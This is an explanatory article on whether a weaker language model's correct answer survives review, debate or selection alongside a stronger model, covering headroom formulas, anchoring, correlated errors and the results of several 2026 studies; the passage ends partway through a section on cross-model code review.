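# When the weaker model is right: does its answer survive discussion with a stronger model?

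## What does it mean for a weaker model's correct answer to survive discussion?

People now often run several large language models on the same question. One model may check another's work, or a group may exchange answers and revise them before the system returns a single result. People usually hope that models with different training will make different mistakes, so that each can catch some of the others'. Whether this works depends on what happens when the models disagree, especially when the less accurate one is right.

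*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) describes a disagreement between two models over how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only the squares of primes do, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, listed the primes, stopped at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that is far more accurate at mathematics, got 11 on its own. The researchers then asked Qwen3-8B to check Llama's answer and warned that it might be wrong. Qwen3-8B wrote down the correct bound of 31, but copied Llama's list, which ended at 29, and answered 10.

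In that example, the better model's correct answer lost out to the worse model's wrong one. A weaker model's correct answer can also lose out to a stronger model's wrong one. On 1,000 competition mathematics questions, Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, was right 22 times where Qwen3-8B was wrong. When Ministral-8B read Qwen3-8B's solutions before writing the final answers, it kept none of its 22 correct answers and switched to Qwen3-8B's answer on 20 of them. Both cases look like *anchoring*, a model's tendency to follow an answer it has seen even where it would have answered differently alone. A system that gives more weight to the weaker model may keep more of those 22 answers, but it will probably also adopt more of the weaker model's errors, such as the list of primes that stops at 29.

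### Stronger, weaker and correct dissent

The *stronger* of two models is the one that is more accurate on the task when each answers alone. Size and price are poor guides. In Zhang and Shrestha's tests, Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got 78.3% of mathematics questions right, while Mistral-Small-24B, six times as large, got 65.4%. Which model is stronger can also depend on the subject. Mistral-Small-24B was slightly ahead of Qwen3-8B on general knowledge (65.2% to 63.9%) and slightly behind it on reasoning (71.6% to 73.8%). *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) also uses measured accuracy, sorting models into high, medium and low performers by running each one alone on 100 logic puzzles of the kind the models later debate.

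The label "weaker" means little when two models score almost the same. On 832 programming tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 43.8% and Mistral-Small-24B scored 43.3%. The difference is four tasks, and a different set of tasks might well reverse the order.

A *correct dissent* is a case in which, answering alone, the weaker model is right and the stronger model is wrong. The *survival rate* is the share of these cases in which the final answer is right. The *breakage rate* is the share of wrong final answers among the questions that only the stronger model gets right alone.

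Measuring these rates takes extra runs, because a model's answer after reading another solution doesn't reliably show what it would have answered alone. Zhang and Shrestha collected three answers to every question in each pairing: one from each model alone and one from the review. In most of their runs, the models always chose the most likely next token, so each had one fixed answer per question. With random sampling, a model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so some answers that seem to be lost in review are lost by chance.

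### Review, debate, voting and selection

In *review*, one model (the author) answers the question, and a second (the reviewer) reads the question and that answer, then writes the final answer. Either model in a pair can be the reviewer, and the results can be quite different depending on which one is.

In *debate*, the models start on equal terms. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes a common procedure. Each model first answers independently and gives its reasons. In every later round, each model receives the question, its own previous response and the other models' previous responses, then updates its response. The most common answer after the last round becomes the group's answer. Wynn and colleagues ran two rounds of revision, while Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, ran four. Review and debate both count as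 discussion because at least one model sees another's answer before the final answer is given.

*Voting* skips the discussion and counts the models' independent answers. If two models disagree, the vote is tied. With three models, one model's correct answer loses whenever the other two agree on a wrong one.

In *selection*, the models also answer independently, but a *selector*, which may be a simple statistical rule or another model, picks one of the answers. The weaker model's answer can be chosen without either model changing its answer. The choice affects whether the final answer is correct only when one model is right and the other is wrong.

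### The four cases, the gap and the headroom

When two models each answer a set of questions alone, every question falls into one of four cases. The table uses an invented set of 1,000 questions.

| Who is right alone | Questions | Right if the stronger model answers | Right under perfect choice | Effect discussion can have on the stronger model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 650 | 650 | 650 | Lower it |
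| Only the stronger | 150 | 150 | 150 | Lower it, through breakage |
| Only the weaker | 50 | 0 | 50 | Raise it, through survival |
| Neither | 150 | 0 | 0 | Raise it |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 850 | |

Perfect choice means taking a right answer whenever either model has one, and it is the ceiling on how accurate choosing between their answers can be. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) computes the same ceiling for teams of four and calls it "At Least One Correct".

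The weaker model scores 650 + 50 = 700. The *capability gap*, which is the stronger model's accuracy alone minus the weaker model's, is therefore 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. The *disagreement rate*, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, is 20%. *Headroom* is the share of all questions that are correct-dissent cases, 5% in the example. It is the most the weaker model could add to the stronger one if a right answer always won when either model had it. (Nilayam and colleagues use the word for something else, a model's whole error rate.)

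These quantities depend on one another. Let *T* be the share of questions only the stronger model gets right and *H* the headroom. The disagreement rate is *T* + *H*. The gap is *T* − *H*, because the questions both models get right count equally towards both accuracies and cancel. Subtracting the gap from the disagreement rate leaves 2*H*, which gives

headroom = (disagreement rate − capability gap) / 2

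or (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 in the example. At a given rate of disagreement, then, a wider gap leaves less headroom.

Calculating headroom requires comparing the two models' answers question by question, because accuracy scores alone don't determine it. If two models get 800 and 700 of 1,000 questions right and share 700 right answers, the weaker one has nothing to add. If they share only 500, headroom is 20%, and always choosing the right answer when either model has it would score 1,000. Across the 48 pairs that Zhang and Shrestha tested, headroom averaged 7.5 points. Models count as disagreeing only when one is right and the other is wrong. Two different wrong answers count as agreement, since choosing between them wouldn't help.

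### When discussion beats the stronger model alone

Compared with the stronger model answering alone, discussion gains the correct-dissent cases that survive and loses the stronger model's own right answers that break. The questions at risk of breakage are those only the stronger model gets right, and their share is headroom plus gap (5 + 10 = 15% in the example). Discussion therefore beats the stronger model alone only if

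headroom × survival rate > (headroom + capability gap) × breakage rate

If only the weaker model is right on 50 questions and only the stronger model is right on 150, the survival rate must be more than three times the breakage rate for discussion to improve on the stronger model's accuracy. For any pair with headroom above zero, the ratio of survival rate to breakage rate must exceed 1 + gap / headroom.

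Suppose that 40% of the weaker model's 50 right answers survive discussion and 10% of the stronger model's 150 break. Discussion then gains 20 questions and loses 15, for a score of 805. Suppose also that a second protocol gives the weaker model's answers more weight, which doubles survival to 80% but triples breakage to 30%. Discussion then gains 40 questions and loses 45, for a score of 795, which is lower than the 800 the stronger model scores on its own.

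A protocol that picked between the two answers by coin toss would have survival and breakage rates of 50% each, and would score 750. Whenever the two rates are equal and above zero, a positive gap means the pair scores below the stronger model alone. To score above it, the discussion has to favor the weaker model's right answers over its wrong ones, and the wider the gap relative to the headroom, the more strongly it has to do so. For Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, the stronger model alone was right on 254 questions and the weaker alone on 22, so the survival rate would have to be more than 11 times the breakage rate. Even if all 22 answers survived, the pair would have to break fewer than 9% of the 254 to come out ahead.

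Studies of review usually use the author's own score as the baseline, which is easy to beat when the author is the weaker model. Qwen3-8B's reviews raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score by 33.2 points but left it 6.4 points below what Qwen3-8B scored alone.

The condition ignores questions on which both models start right or both start wrong. Discussion can turn some of these right answers wrong and some of the wrong answers right, and a complete account would include the net effect, which tends to be small. Zhang and Shrestha found that when the stronger model reviewed, on average 2.9% of all questions went from both wrong to right and 1.9% went from both right to wrong. When the weaker model reviewed, the figures were 1.4% and 1.9%.

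Individual pairs can differ from these averages, though. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Ministral-8B, it lost 97 of the 254 answers that only it had right, but its total fell by only 40, from 783 to 743. It therefore made a net gain of 57 on the other questions. At most 22 of these could have come from questions that only Ministral-8B had right. The remaining net gain of at least 35 must have come from questions that both models initially had right or both had wrong.

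### Holding an answer, adopting it, and getting the group's answer right

Studies often use "survived" for three different events: the weaker model keeps its right answer, the stronger model adopts that answer, and the group's final answer is right. The survival rate refers only to the last of these.

The protocol determines whether the weaker model must keep its correct answer, or another model must adopt it, for that answer to become the final one. If the weaker model is the reviewer, keeping its answer is enough, since whatever it writes is final. If the stronger model is the reviewer, the weaker one has already finished, so the stronger one must adopt its answer. In a three-model debate that ends in a vote, a weaker model that is right against two stronger ones with the same wrong answer can keep its answer to the end and still lose two to one, so it must also persuade one of them. Two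 debaters that revise simultaneously could even swap answers, with the stronger adopting the right one as the weaker drops it. If the protocol selects the final answer from those the models gave, the right one can be chosen even if no other model adopts it.

Nilayam and colleagues measure adoption by *reception*, the probability that a model which starts wrong becomes right after an exchange with a peer that starts right. A *harmful revision* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing another model's answer. A model with high reception can still have little net gain. In one of their debates, when Gemma-3-12B started wrong and the weaker Qwen-7B started right, Gemma became right 62.5% of the time. This corrected 6.7% of all Gemma's answers, but harmful revisions where only Gemma had started right affected another 5.2%.

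Counting changed answers is even less informative. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated 487 cases in a five-agent debate where a model kept its answer after reflecting on it and after seeing the others' answers without their reasoning, then switched to a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

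A model may hold one answer in private while stating another in public. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) collect two answers from each model in every round: one that the group sees, and one from a separate query in which the model is told that no one will see its reply. *Withholding* means stating the majority's answer in public while giving a different one in private. The researchers note that the private reply need not be what a model "believes". Whether or not it is, a correct answer that stays private cannot correct the other models.

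### One opponent, several opponents, and who is in the minority

When a weaker model discusses a question with one stronger model, each sees only one answer besides its own. With several stronger models, the weaker one may face a majority. This difference is qualitative in Mansuri and colleagues' mathematical model of group discussion, where members tend to adopt the majority answer they can see. In that model, a small correct minority dies out if members withhold their answers above a critical rate, but this threshold exists only if each member sees at least three others. In a pair, a single correct statement is already the visible majority for the member who reads it. Similarly, in Wynn and colleagues' experiments, models were most likely to drop a correct answer when no other member shared it.

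The votes in a majority may also not be independent. Nilayam and colleagues ran three copies of Gemma-3-12B on 262 hard mathematics problems, with the same prompt and no random sampling. Before any discussion, the copies' average accuracy was 67.81%. The share of problems that at least two copies got right was the same, and so was the share that at least one got right, so the copies were right and wrong on the same problems. A weaker model that disagrees with all three is outvoted three to one by what is in effect a single opinion.

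A minority answer can also come from the stronger model. If two weak models share a misconception, a strong model that disagrees with them is in the minority, so Wu and colleagues treat a strong model in the minority and a weak model in the minority as separate factors. In some of the experiments by Pappu and colleagues, the "expert" is a team member that received extra information, and its teammates may be copies of the same model. Findings about minorities and experts therefore apply to weaker models only where we can tell which model had the right answer before the discussion.

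## How often is the weaker model right when the stronger one is wrong?

Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs, which came from 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and covered four subjects. On average, exactly one of the two models was right on 25.7% of questions, and only the weaker model was right on 7.5% (the "headroom"). The weaker model was therefore the right one on about 29% of the questions that only one model got right (7.5 / 25.7).

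That figure is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't describe any particular pair. Pooling all the disagreements gives a similar result. The weaker model alone was right in 5,883 of them and the stronger model alone in 15,364, so the weaker model was right in 27.7% of the cases where exactly one model was right.

The rate is lower if we instead ask how often the weaker model is right when the stronger one is wrong, because both models miss many of these questions. The table gives averages over the 12 pairs in each subject, calculated from Zhang and Shrestha's results.

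| Subject | Only stronger right | Only weaker right (headroom) | Neither right | Weaker model's share of disagreements | Weaker right when stronger is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.2% | 5.4% | 24.0% | 21% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 19.5% | 8.7% | 29.9% | 31% | 22% |
| Code | 13.8% | 7.6% | 51.6% | 36% | 13% |
| Reasoning | 19.1% | 8.5% | 22.2% | 31% | 28% |
| Average | 18.2% | 7.5% | 31.9% | 29% | 19% |

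When the stronger model is wrong, the weaker one is right about one time in five. These averages depend on which pairs the researchers picked. They sorted the models in each subject into strong, middle and weak tiers, and generally took one pair with high headroom and one with low headroom from each combination of tiers. A pair used in practice could easily be far from these averages.

### Why a wider gap leaves less headroom

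By the earlier formula for headroom, each extra 10 points of gap would cost 5 points of headroom if the disagreement rate stayed the same. Models that are further apart also tend to disagree more, which makes up for some of the loss, but not enough. Within subjects, Zhang and Shrestha found a correlation of −0.73 between gap and headroom. Some of their pairs show how large the effect is:

| Pair (stronger first) | Subject | Gap | Headroom | Weaker model's share of disagreements |
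|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Small-24B | Code | 0.5 | 8.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Ministral-8B | Knowledge | 2.4 | 13.6 | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-3B | Knowledge | 26.9 | 5.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 25.9 | 1.7 | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 39.6 | 1.2 | 3% |

In the last pair, Llama-3.1-8B got 40.9% of the questions right, and Qwen3-8B also got 97% of those right. Nilayam and colleagues call this pattern *near-nested* correctness, meaning that the weaker model's right answers are almost a subset of the stronger one's. If the two models' right answers were independent, Llama-3.1-8B would get 40.9% of Qwen3-8B's errors right, and headroom would be 7.9 points rather than 1.2.

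The weaker model's right answers aren't always this close to being a subset of the stronger model's, even when the accuracy gap is substantial. Nilayam and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-7B on 300 open-ended questions that require combining several facts. Qwen-7B was 10.8 percentage points less accurate, but their figures imply that it was right and Gemma wrong in about 11% of cases.

Some headroom comes from lucky guesses. The gap between Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-3B is nearly the same in knowledge as in mathematics, but the headroom is three times as large in knowledge. The knowledge questions are multiple choice, mostly with ten options. Random guessing on the 30% of them that Qwen3-32B missed would produce about 3 points of headroom, which is most of the difference between the two subjects.

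In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right with the options, but without them there were 10 questions that no model got right. A weaker model that picks the right option by luck has no good argument to offer in a discussion.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

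Two models have *correlated errors* if they fail on the same questions more often than their error rates alone would predict. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. They apply it to false claims that two models both accept as true, but it holds for errors of any kind. If the stronger model's error rate is *s*, the weaker one's is *w* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then

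share both get wrong = *sw* + *r*√(*s*(1 − *s*)*w*(1 − *w*))

Headroom is *s* minus this quantity. The quantity's first term is the overlap expected by chance, and its second is the extra overlap from correlation. Headroom therefore shrinks as the errors become more correlated, and it cannot exceed the stronger model's error rate.

Models' errors can be correlated because some questions are hard for every model and others have a wrong answer in the answer key. Models from different companies may also learn the same misconceptions from overlapping training data, or the same habits from similar training methods.

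Difficulty seems to explain only part of why models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was also much less accurate than it would have been with independent errors. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, explained at most about a third of that gap in accuracy.

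Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

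This measure can't be used to estimate the headroom, because the headroom doesn't depend on whether two wrong answers match. But when they do match, there is no disagreement that might prompt someone to check.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. They used the probabilities that two models assign to each option to calculate how often the models would choose the same one, then subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the trend.

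Those comparisons are between models of about equal ability. They suggest that two strong models can gain less from each other than two weak ones can, but they don't show that a strong model's errors increasingly resemble a weak model's. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned 12 pairs of unequal models on correct answers and tested them on 15 language tasks. The larger models averaged 86.3% and the smaller ones 79.2%. Choosing the right answer whenever either model had it would have raised the score to 89.2%, so the headroom over the larger models was 2.9 points.

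Choosing a second model from a different company may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors in these tests. The models' error rates would produce the rest even if their errors were independent.

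### Frontier models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the most relevant 2026 data on pairing frontier models with small ones. Models chose the better of two responses, and the paper compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91–93% accurate on 400 choices, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The error correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, was only 0.07.

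Much of that low correlation may reflect noise rather than any real strength of the small models. The six frontier models in the study averaged 89% accuracy and the five small ones 66%. Putting these averages into the formula above gives headroom of about 6 points, so a small model would be right on 57% of a frontier model's errors, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The frontier model would be right and the small one wrong on about 29% of the choices, almost five times as often as the reverse.

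In mathematics, the weaker model has even fewer chances to be right when the stronger one is wrong. Teng-Ruei Chen's *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports that two reasoning models each scored 96.1%, while a model with 70 billion parameters scored 76.2%. The weaker model could therefore add at most 3.9 points to either stronger model's score. Chen also warns that random sampling inflates measures of what a group of models could achieve together, because a question counts as solved if any model happened to get it right on the recorded attempt.

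None of these studies reports headroom for a current frontier model paired with a small one on open-ended questions. Zhang and Shrestha tested no closed frontier models. Josef Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but reports what the whole pool could achieve rather than what one model could add to another. In one experiment, GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored 74.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 92.1%, so headroom was at most 7.9 points. If their errors were as correlated as those of the average pair in Chen's main pool (0.46), headroom would be about half a point. The base rate of three in ten therefore comes from smaller models. When a frontier model is paired with a much weaker one, I expect the weaker model to be right in a smaller share of their disagreements.

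### The case for siding with the stronger model

Suppose we know that exactly one of two models is right, and we know nothing else about the question. The stronger model is then the better bet, because a positive gap means that it is right in more of these cases than the weaker one. The probability that the weaker model is the right one is

headroom / (2 × headroom + capability gap)

which is always below one half. With Zhang and Shrestha's averages, the odds favor the stronger model by 18.2 to 7.5, or about 2.4 to 1. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics they are about 34 to 1, while for Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B in code they are almost even.

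The argument for always deferring to the stronger model is weaker in practice than it sounds. When two models disagree, both may be wrong, so the stronger model can be more likely to be right than the weaker one and still be wrong most of the time. The models also have to be ranked on questions similar to the one at hand, since a model that is stronger overall may be weaker in a particular subject. And a system that always defers keeps all of the stronger model's right answers but scores exactly what that model scores alone, with a survival rate of zero.

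### What would justify siding with the weaker model?

When the odds favor the stronger model by 2.4 to 1, we should side with the weaker model only if we have evidence that is more than 2.4 times as likely to appear when the weaker model is right as when the stronger one is. Suppose the weaker model expresses high confidence in 60% of its correct dissents but in only 20% of the disagreements where the stronger model is right. High confidence is then three times as likely when the weaker model is right, so we should side with it, though the probability that it is right is only about 56%. At odds of 34 to 1, the same evidence would be far too weak.

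The question alone gives little indication of which model will be right. Josef Chen used a pool of 15 models to train several *routers*, programs that choose a model for each question before any model has answered. The best router captured 9% of the possible gain over the most accurate single model, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When GPT-5-mini did the routing, with a description of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the model that was most accurate overall. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), covering 33 models and 21 datasets, also found that the models complement each other strongly but that routers often fail to pick the one that is right.

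Confidence is more promising, but only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Zhang and Shrestha tried a simple rule that returned whichever answer had the higher average log-probability per token, a measure of how probable the words were according to the model that wrote them. The rule scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone and wasn't significantly better than it for any of the 48 pairs. One likely reason is that these scores aren't on the same scale in different models, so a weaker model's wrong answer can still get the higher score.

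The researchers did better when they trained a separate selector for each pair on questions with known answers. The selector used token probabilities, answer lengths and similar features to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. It beat the stronger model alone by 1.2 points, about 15% of the headroom. A separate judge model, given the question and both answers, gained 4.1 points, more than half of the headroom. But the judge may have been able to answer some of the questions itself, in which case the gain came from a third model's ability rather than from the original pair's confidence.

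Consistency can also separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Josef Chen sampled five answers per question from GPT-5-nano and measured how often they agreed. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. But this figure includes easy questions that Opus 4.8 would also get right. A model is probably less consistent on the hard questions that a stronger one gets wrong, so consistency may be much less informative there.

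A checkable argument can settle a disagreement regardless of which model is usually right. In the earlier question about numbers with three divisors, it's enough to point out that 31 is prime and that its square, 961, is below 1,000. For code, a good set of tests can also settle a disagreement. Zhang and Shrestha graded programs by running such tests, but their selector used only the programs' text and structure. Its 0.5-point gain on code was not statistically significant.

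Private information and tools can also make the weaker model more likely to be right. If it has read a document that the stronger model hasn't, or used a tool for a calculation that the stronger model did without one, it may be the more accurate of the two on that question. Their accuracy should therefore be compared using the information and tools each one actually has. The tool's output still has to be relevant and correct, and a calculator doesn't help if the model enters the wrong equation.

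## What happens to the weaker model's right answer when one model reviews the other?

The reviewer reads the question and the author's solution, then writes the final answer. It must decide whether to keep the author's answer without an independent answer to compare it with. The weaker model can be either author or reviewer, and its right answers become the final answer far more often in one role than in the other.

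Zhang and Shrestha had the two models in each of their 48 pairs review each other's solutions, which makes 96 *review directions*. They used 2,500 competition mathematics problems, 2,500 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 832 programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions. Programs rather than models graded all the answers. The researchers told each reviewer that the proposed solution might be right or wrong, and asked it to keep a correct solution, fix an incorrect one, and return a complete solution either way. They didn't reveal which model had written the solution, so the reviewer couldn't defer to that model's reputation.

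### The first answer usually wins

The table covers questions that only one of the two models answers correctly on its own. It shows the share of these questions that end with a correct final answer, averaged over the review directions.

| Which model is right alone | It writes first and the other reviews | The other writes first and it reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weaker | 76% | 17% |
| Only the stronger | 85% | 40% |

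Whether a model's right answer survives depends more on whether the model is the author or the reviewer than on whether it is the stronger model. The weaker model's right answers survive 76% of the time when it is the author and 17% when it is the reviewer, a difference of 59 points. For the stronger model, the difference is 45 points. When the two models are compared in the same role, the stronger model's advantage is 9 points as author and 23 points as reviewer.

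Wrong first answers are also hard to correct. When the stronger model reviews, it ends up wrong on 60% of the questions that it alone could have solved. When the weaker model reviews, it barely distinguishes between the stronger model's right and wrong answers. The final answer is right in 85% of the cases where only the stronger model was right, and wrong in 83% of the cases where only the weaker model was right.

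In the earlier question about numbers with three divisors, Llama-3.1-8B listed primes "less than 31", which wrongly excluded 31. When Qwen3-8B reviewed the answer, it corrected the limit but still copied the list Llama had made with the wrong one.

This kind of copying seems common. When only the reviewer had the right answer and it gave that answer up, it switched to the author's wrong one 53% of the time if it was the stronger model and 65% of the time if it was the weaker one. In the programming tasks, the reviewer's own program was never identical to the author's before review, but the two programs were identical after review on 21% of tasks.

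### Is the author's answer to blame?

The extra review pass by itself explains few of the right answers that reviewers lose. Zhang and Shrestha tested this by giving reviewers their own earlier answers with the same review prompt. Across 11 directions, the reviewers had 468 right answers in mathematics that the author lacked. They kept 467 of these when they reviewed their own work and 306 when they reviewed the author's. In knowledge, they kept 449 of 493 when they reviewed their own work and 218 when they reviewed the author's.

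Models may also favor their own writing, which would make them look steadier in this test than they are. Self-review hardly changed their total scores either, so they mostly kept the answer they read and corrected few of their own mistakes.

The instruction to keep a correct solution may also lead reviewers to give up right answers, since it makes the author's answer the default. The researchers removed it in four directions and asked the reviewer to solve the question and commit to an answer before considering the author's. Reviewers then kept 55% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the original prompt. When a reviewer committed to the right answer and the author was wrong, the reviewer kept its answer in 143 of 144 cases. But the author's solution was already in the prompt, and reviewers often committed to a different answer from the one they gave alone. Of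 these 479 changed answers, 270 matched the author's. In mathematics, reviewers often skipped the commitment, so the experiment only partly tested whether the instruction was responsible.

The researchers also had the reviewer answer first in a separate call, then compare both solutions in an extra call without being told which was its own. Reviewers then gave the right final answer on 77–79% of the mathematics and knowledge questions that only they had solved, up from 42% in ordinary review. But when only the author was right, the final answer was right just 53–60% of the time, down from 86%. The reviewers often went back to their own wrong answers. The comparison helped when the stronger model was the reviewer and hurt when the weaker one was.

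Most of these experiments ran the Qwen3 models with *thinking* off, so the models did not write out long reasoning before answering. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B working alone answered 482 of 500 mathematics questions correctly, up from 414. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers, there were 270 questions that it had answered correctly and Llama had not. It kept its right answer on 252 of them and gave Llama's answer on only three of the other 18. When it reviewed Qwen3-32B's answers, it changed 21 of 64 such right answers to wrong ones, and 14 of those matched Qwen3-32B's answer.

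Zhang and Shrestha conclude that a thinking reviewer seems to stop following a weaker author but still follows a stronger one. Their numbers don't quite fit that description. Qwen3-32B, answering without thinking, missed at least the 64 questions that only Qwen3-8B solved, so it scored at most 436 out of 500. It was the weaker model on those questions, and its mistakes may simply have been harder to spot than Llama's.

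When both models used thinking, the three Qwen3 models tested each scored 96–98% alone, which left little for review to add or destroy. The reviewers still kept only 24 of the 48 right answers that they alone had, but they kept 47 of the 48 that the author model alone had. Random sampling may account for some of these losses.

### Why review rarely beats the stronger model

The next table breaks down the average change in accuracy relative to the stronger model alone, in percentage points of all questions.

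| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's right answers that survive | +5.8 | +1.4 |
| Stronger model's right answers that break | −9.8 | −2.5 |
| Net change on all other questions | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Total | −3.1 | −1.6 |

In the average pair, only the stronger model is right on 18.2% of questions and only the weaker one on about 7.5%. For gains to match losses on these questions, the survival rate would have to be about 2.4 times the breakage rate. Dividing the gains and losses in the table by those shares gives a survival rate of about 76% and a breakage rate of 54% when the stronger model reviews, and 19% and 14% when the weaker one does. The ratio is about 1.4 in both cases. These rates differ slightly from the earlier percentages because pairs with more such questions now count for more.

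Letting the weaker model write first makes its right answers about four times as likely to survive, but it also makes the stronger model's right answers about four times as likely to be lost. The order determines which model gets more weight, but it does little to help the pair tell which one is right.

Only 9 of the 96 directions significantly beat the stronger model working alone. Another 19 lifted the author to about the stronger model's level, and 22 improved on a weaker author but stayed below the stronger model. Review made no clear difference to the author's score in 23 directions and lowered it in the remaining 23. With this many comparisons, one or two of the nine successes could be luck.

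Eight of the nine had the weaker model as reviewer, and in seven of those the capability gap was at most 7 points. But among the 26 directions in which a weaker model reviewed a model less than 8 points ahead of it, only seven beat the stronger model, and seven were significantly worse.

In these close pairs, the successful reviewers got their own right answers through 23% of the time, about as often as the harmful ones (25%). Headroom was also similar, at 8.7 and 7.4 points. But when only the author was right, the final answer ended up wrong 8% of the time with the successful reviewers and 28% with the harmful ones. Survival was therefore nearly three times this breakage rate in the successful directions, enough to overcome a small gap, but lower than breakage in the harmful ones.

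A stronger reviewer is misled less often when the gap between the models is wider. When the models are at least 14 points apart, the reviewer keeps the right answer on 60% of the questions that only it gets right, compared with 33% when they are closer. But these questions are also about twice as common when the gap is wider (30% of all questions instead of 14%), so the pair's accuracy falls further below the stronger model's as the gap grows.

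### Capability transfer and verification

When the stronger model reviewed the weaker model's answers, the final answers were on average 7.6 points more accurate than the originals. Questions that the stronger model could have solved alone added 8.4 points, more than the whole gain. Losing right answers that only the weaker model had found took away 1.8 points, and the remaining questions added 0.9.

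Zhang and Shrestha call the 8.4 points *capability transfer*, because the reviewer supplies answers it could have given on its own. They reserve *verification* for accuracy beyond what either model achieves alone. A company that measures only the improvement over the author can't tell the two apart, and may pay for two models when one would do better. This measure becomes more misleading as the gap between the models widens. Each extra 10 points of gap went with 8.2 more points of gain over a weaker author, but also with a final result 1.8 points further below the stronger model.

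This distinction is based on results, not on what happens inside the model. A correction counts as capability transfer if the reviewer would have solved the question alone, even if it found the error by careful checking. That makes sense for deciding what to buy, since a single call to the stronger model would get the same answer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer never really checks anything.

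### Choosing between independent answers

Anchoring can't happen if neither model sees the other's answer. The researchers trained a selector to pick between the models' independent answers. It was only 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, but it was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model (significantly better in 34 of the 48 pairs) and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one (significantly better in 28). It was not significantly worse than either kind of review in any pair.

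The selector also used less compute. If compute is the number of parameters times the number of tokens read and written, the selector used 1.9 times as much as the stronger model alone, while review used 2.6 to 2.8 times as much, partly because reviewers have to read the author's whole solution. If each written token counts as four read ones, which is closer to how generation is priced, selection and review use almost the same amount, but the selector is still more accurate.

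Zhang and Shrestha argue that training the selector on questions with known answers is fair, because finding out which model is stronger also takes such questions. But their untrained rule, which uses only token probabilities, did worse on average than either kind of review. Keeping the answers independent preserves the headroom, but benefiting from it still requires some way to recognize a right answer.

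Most of that headroom is gone after review. Before review, a perfect judge could have beaten the stronger model alone by 7.5 points. After review, a perfect judge choosing between the author's answer and the reviewer's final answer would beat it by only 0.6 points if the stronger model had reviewed, and by 2.8 if the weaker one had. A team that wants a second opinion should therefore collect it before showing the second model the first one's work.

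### Reviews by closed models

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two closed models that were current earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models wrote and reviewed programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. Reviewers could read the code but not run it. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

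| Author | No review | Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

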